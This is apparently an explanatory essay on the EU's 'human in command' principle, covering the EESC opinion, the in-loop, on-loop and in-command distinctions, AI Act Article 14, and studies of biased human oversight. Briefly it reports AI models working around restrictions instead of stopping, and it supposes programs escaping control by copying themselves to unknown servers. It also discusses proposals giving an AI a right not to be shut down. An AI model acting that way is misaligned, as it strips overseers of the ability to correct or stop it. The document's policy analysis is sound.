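Nobody directs an ownerless program, so it is a problem for more than liability law. The EESC's other main demand, that there should always be a human in command, would rule such programs out.

### What the committee asked for

The EESC opinion uses "human in command" in four paragraphs, with two rather different meanings. In paragraphs 1.6 and 3.42, the phrase applies to machines in general and means that developers should build AI responsibly and safely, machines should remain machines, and people should be able to keep control of them at all times. Just before paragraph 3.42, the opinion mentions that some experts want a kill switch or reset button for systems that escape control.

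In paragraphs 3.25 and 3.27, "human in command" is about a person's job. The committee wanted workers to help develop the AI systems they would work alongside, so that they kept enough autonomy and control and still enjoyed their work. It also wanted everyone to learn from an early age how to work with AI. In paragraph 3.12, which does not use the phrase, the committee added that someone must settle which decisions AI may and may not take and when a human should step in, but it did not say who.

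Muller went further in the EESC press release, saying that people should also decide "if, when and how" they use AI, and giving jobs, care and medical decisions as examples. The "if" matters most, because a hospital can supervise a diagnostic program well without anyone having asked whether patients want a program to diagnose them.

The opinion is less clear about which people should be in command. Suppose a warehouse manager uses a program to set the pace for the workers who pick goods. The manager controls the program, which satisfies paragraph 1.6, but the pickers have less control over their work than before, which is what paragraph 3.25 was supposed to prevent. The committee represents both employers and unions, and it did not say whose control comes first.

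A year later Muller gave a narrower account, which Agence Europe reported. She said that when the risk is high, a human should decide, perhaps with a machine's help. In other cases the machine may decide, provided that a human can explain the reasons for the decision, and this is what she then meant by being "in command".

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

In April 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, of which Muller was a member, defined human command alongside two other forms of oversight. *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the definitions. With a human in the loop, people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group said "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". With a human on the loop, people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor it in operation. With a human in command, people oversee everything the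 system does, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it, which can include not using it in a particular situation.

Take a retailer that receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs as shop managers and has a program that scores them.

With a recruiter in the loop, a rejection goes out only after the recruiter has looked at the application and approved the decision. This takes 100 hours at three minutes per application but only about eleven at twenty seconds, so the retailer will be tempted to choose the shorter review.

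With a recruiter on the loop, the program sends the rejections itself. The recruiter reads a weekly report on who is getting through and can pause the program if, for example, it has rejected nearly everyone over fifty. By then some of those people will already have received their rejections.

Being in command starts earlier, when the retailer's managers, ideally with staff representatives, decide whether a program should score applicants at all. They might let it check only that applicants have the required qualifications, or let it rank people but never reject them. They also choose between the other two arrangements and decide what results would make them drop the program.

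Human command can therefore exist with either of the other arrangements, or with neither. Nobody needs to approve each of a spam filter's decisions, as long as someone sensible chose to install it and can remove it. Conversely, a recruiter can be in the loop without being in command if head office bought the program and requires everyone to use it.

EU data protection law already restricts letting the program reject people by itself. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people generally have a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", according to regulators' guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). A recruiter who clicks "approve" 2,000 times without reading anything would probably not count as human involvement.

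### Does human command rule out legal personality?

The European Parliament and the committee agreed on human control. In paragraph 3 of its 2017 resolution, Parliament called it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". The same paragraph says that robots should complement human abilities and not replace them, which is close to what the committee wrote about work. Parliament evidently saw no contradiction between human control and the electronic persons it mentioned in paragraph 59.

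This is in some tension with recital AA, where Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". The most sophisticated autonomous robots, the candidates for personhood, would then be the furthest from anyone's control. The two passages are consistent only if control means being able to intervene, as an owner can switch off a mower that otherwise chooses its own route.

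Legal personality and human command can each exist without the other. A company is a legal person, but its directors decide what it does. A legislature could give a delivery robot a compensation fund and the capacity to be sued, and still let its owner switch it off, retrain it or scrap it. Refusing personality does not keep a machine under control either, because a program without legal personality could still escape by copying itself to servers its owner does not know about.

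The two demands are still connected in practice, partly through rights. If an electronic person had only duties, its owner's control would be unaffected. If it could own property and make contracts for its own benefit, as Salib and Goldstein propose for very capable systems, the owner could no longer take its money or cancel its contracts at will. If it had a right not to be shut down, the owner would need a legal justification to switch it off. Electronic personhood therefore conflicts with the committee's two demands to the extent that it gives the electronic person rights against the people who are supposed to command it. Parliament never said which rights, if any, an electronic person would have.

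The other connection is moral hazard, which can weaken an owner's supervision of a robot. In *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), an opinion drafted by Franca Salis-Madinier, the EESC warned that oversight of AI systems "may not be sufficient to define who is responsible". It asked for rules assigning responsibility to "natural persons or legal entities". That position is sensible, and it means that human command needs liability rules beside it, but not that every form of electronic personhood would defeat human command.

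### The phrase after 2017

The committee itself kept using the phrase. In a 2018 opinion on the Digital Europe programme, the EESC repeated its demand that the principle "be enforced", especially at work. In 2019 it cited the 2017 opinion when it wrote that trustworthy AI requires human control of machines. It explained that this means people must remain free to decide differently from the AI system, and workers must learn how to stop a machine in an emergency.

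The opinion's influence on others is harder to establish. Muller told Agence Europe in June 2018 that the Commission had taken up her suggestions "almost 100%". According to EU Reporter, she had also said that the Commission's plan for an expert group on AI fully took on board the committee's requests of nine months earlier. In both cases she was assessing her own work as rapporteur, and her claims concern the committee's programme as a whole. The best evidence that the opinion influenced the use of "human in command" is that the Expert Group, which included Muller, defined the phrase two years later. The opinion is therefore a likely source, but this does not prove it.

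The phrase also appears in *Work for a brighter future* (2019), the report of a commission that the International Labour Organization set up under Cyril Ramaphosa and Stefan Löfven. Its members "subscribe to" a human-in-command approach in which "the final decisions affecting work are taken by human beings, not algorithms". The wording suggests that they had found the phrase elsewhere, but the passage does not credit the EESC. Their version is stricter than the EESC's in one respect. The EESC wanted someone to settle which decisions AI may take, whereas the commission ruled out letting AI take any final decision affecting work. The commission also wanted workers and managers to negotiate how jobs are designed, much as the EESC had.

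In June 2020 the main European employers' organisations and the European Trade Union Confederation signed an agreement on digitalisation. The European Social Partners (2020) called their chapter on AI "Artificial intelligence and guaranteeing the human in control principle". "Control" is weaker than the EESC's "command", because one can control a machine that someone else decided to buy. But the agreement sets out a five-stage process in which employers and workers' representatives jointly explore new technology, assess it, agree on a strategy, adopt measures and review the results. This gives workers some of the influence the EESC wanted for them. It does not give them a veto, and the signatories were careful to respect "employers' prerogatives in terms of work organisation".

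By 2025 both sides of a dispute about regulation could appeal to human command. When the EESC debated an opinion on AI at work in January of that year, 22 members proposed replacing the whole text. Their amendment, in the EESC's *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025), said that AI "must always follow the human in command principle", but that EU law already followed it and new legislation on AI at work was therefore unnecessary. The committee did not adopt the amendment as its opinion. Since both sides could use the principle, it gives legislators little guidance until someone specifies who is in command and what they can do.

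### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific. Article 14, on "human oversight", requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, stop the system, or decide not to use it in a particular situation. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

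The retailer's program would be a high-risk system, because the Act's list includes recruitment. These duties were due to apply to it from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The European standard on human oversight was also late. It was still in development when the Spanish supervisory agency AESIA (2025) published guidance on the subject in December 2025.

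Article 14 covers much of what the committee meant by control, but it is weaker than the rule Muller described in 2018, that human beings should take high-risk decisions. It lets a high-risk system produce decisions as long as a person can override them. It requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where, with some exceptions, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The committee had noticed the difference when the Commission proposed the Act. It objected that the draft did not make it clear enough that AI should help people decide better, and that the draft's requirements could not always prevent harm.

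Article 14 does not give workers a part in design. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the Act does not require employers to involve them in developing it. The Act addresses whether to use AI at all mainly in Article 5, which bans a few practices, including most software that infers employees' emotions. For everything else, the Act leaves that decision to whoever buys the system.

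Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This corresponds to the committee's demand for control at all times, but the code cannot determine which tasks people should give to a model.

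### Can people keep control?

Rules like these work only if machines follow them and people notice when a machine doesn't. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

Experiments on human overseers are also discouraging. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI that in some cases favoured applicants of one race. The researchers had matched the main candidates for quality. Without recommendations, or with an unbiased AI, participants chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor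 or unimportant sometimes followed the bias.

The participants were not necessarily careless. If two applicants are equally good, following a recommendation is a reasonable way to choose between them, and no single choice looks wrong. The bias shows up only across many decisions, so a recruiter in the loop, who sees one application at a time, is badly placed to detect it, while someone on the loop with a table of results by race could spot it quickly. The participants also had no real vacancy to fill and no employer to answer to.

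Human oversight did not prevent discrimination in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. Overseers were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. The fair AI made choices less biased by gender, though participants' own prejudices still affected their decisions. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers needed guidance on when to override the AI.

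These results count heavily against the idea that a person who can override a system will correct its mistakes, which is most of what Article 14 provides for. They count less against human command, whose defenders can reasonably reply that command includes the choice not to deploy. If tests show that recruiters cannot catch a program's errors, the people in command should not rely on them to do so. They can buy a fairer program, use the current one for something harmless, or go back to reading applications. In the second experiment, the choice of AI made more difference than the overseer did, and whoever is in command makes that choice.

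The reply depends on someone testing the program together with its overseers before using it, and being willing to give up the time savings if the test goes badly. The retailer saves 89 hours by having its recruiter spend twenty seconds on each application instead of three minutes, but the mistakes mostly harm the rejected applicants, who have no say in whether the retailer uses the program. Choosing carefully beforehand also doesn't secure control "at all times", because a system can behave well in tests and badly a year later. Meeting the committee's demand then depends on whether anyone would notice and could still turn the system off.
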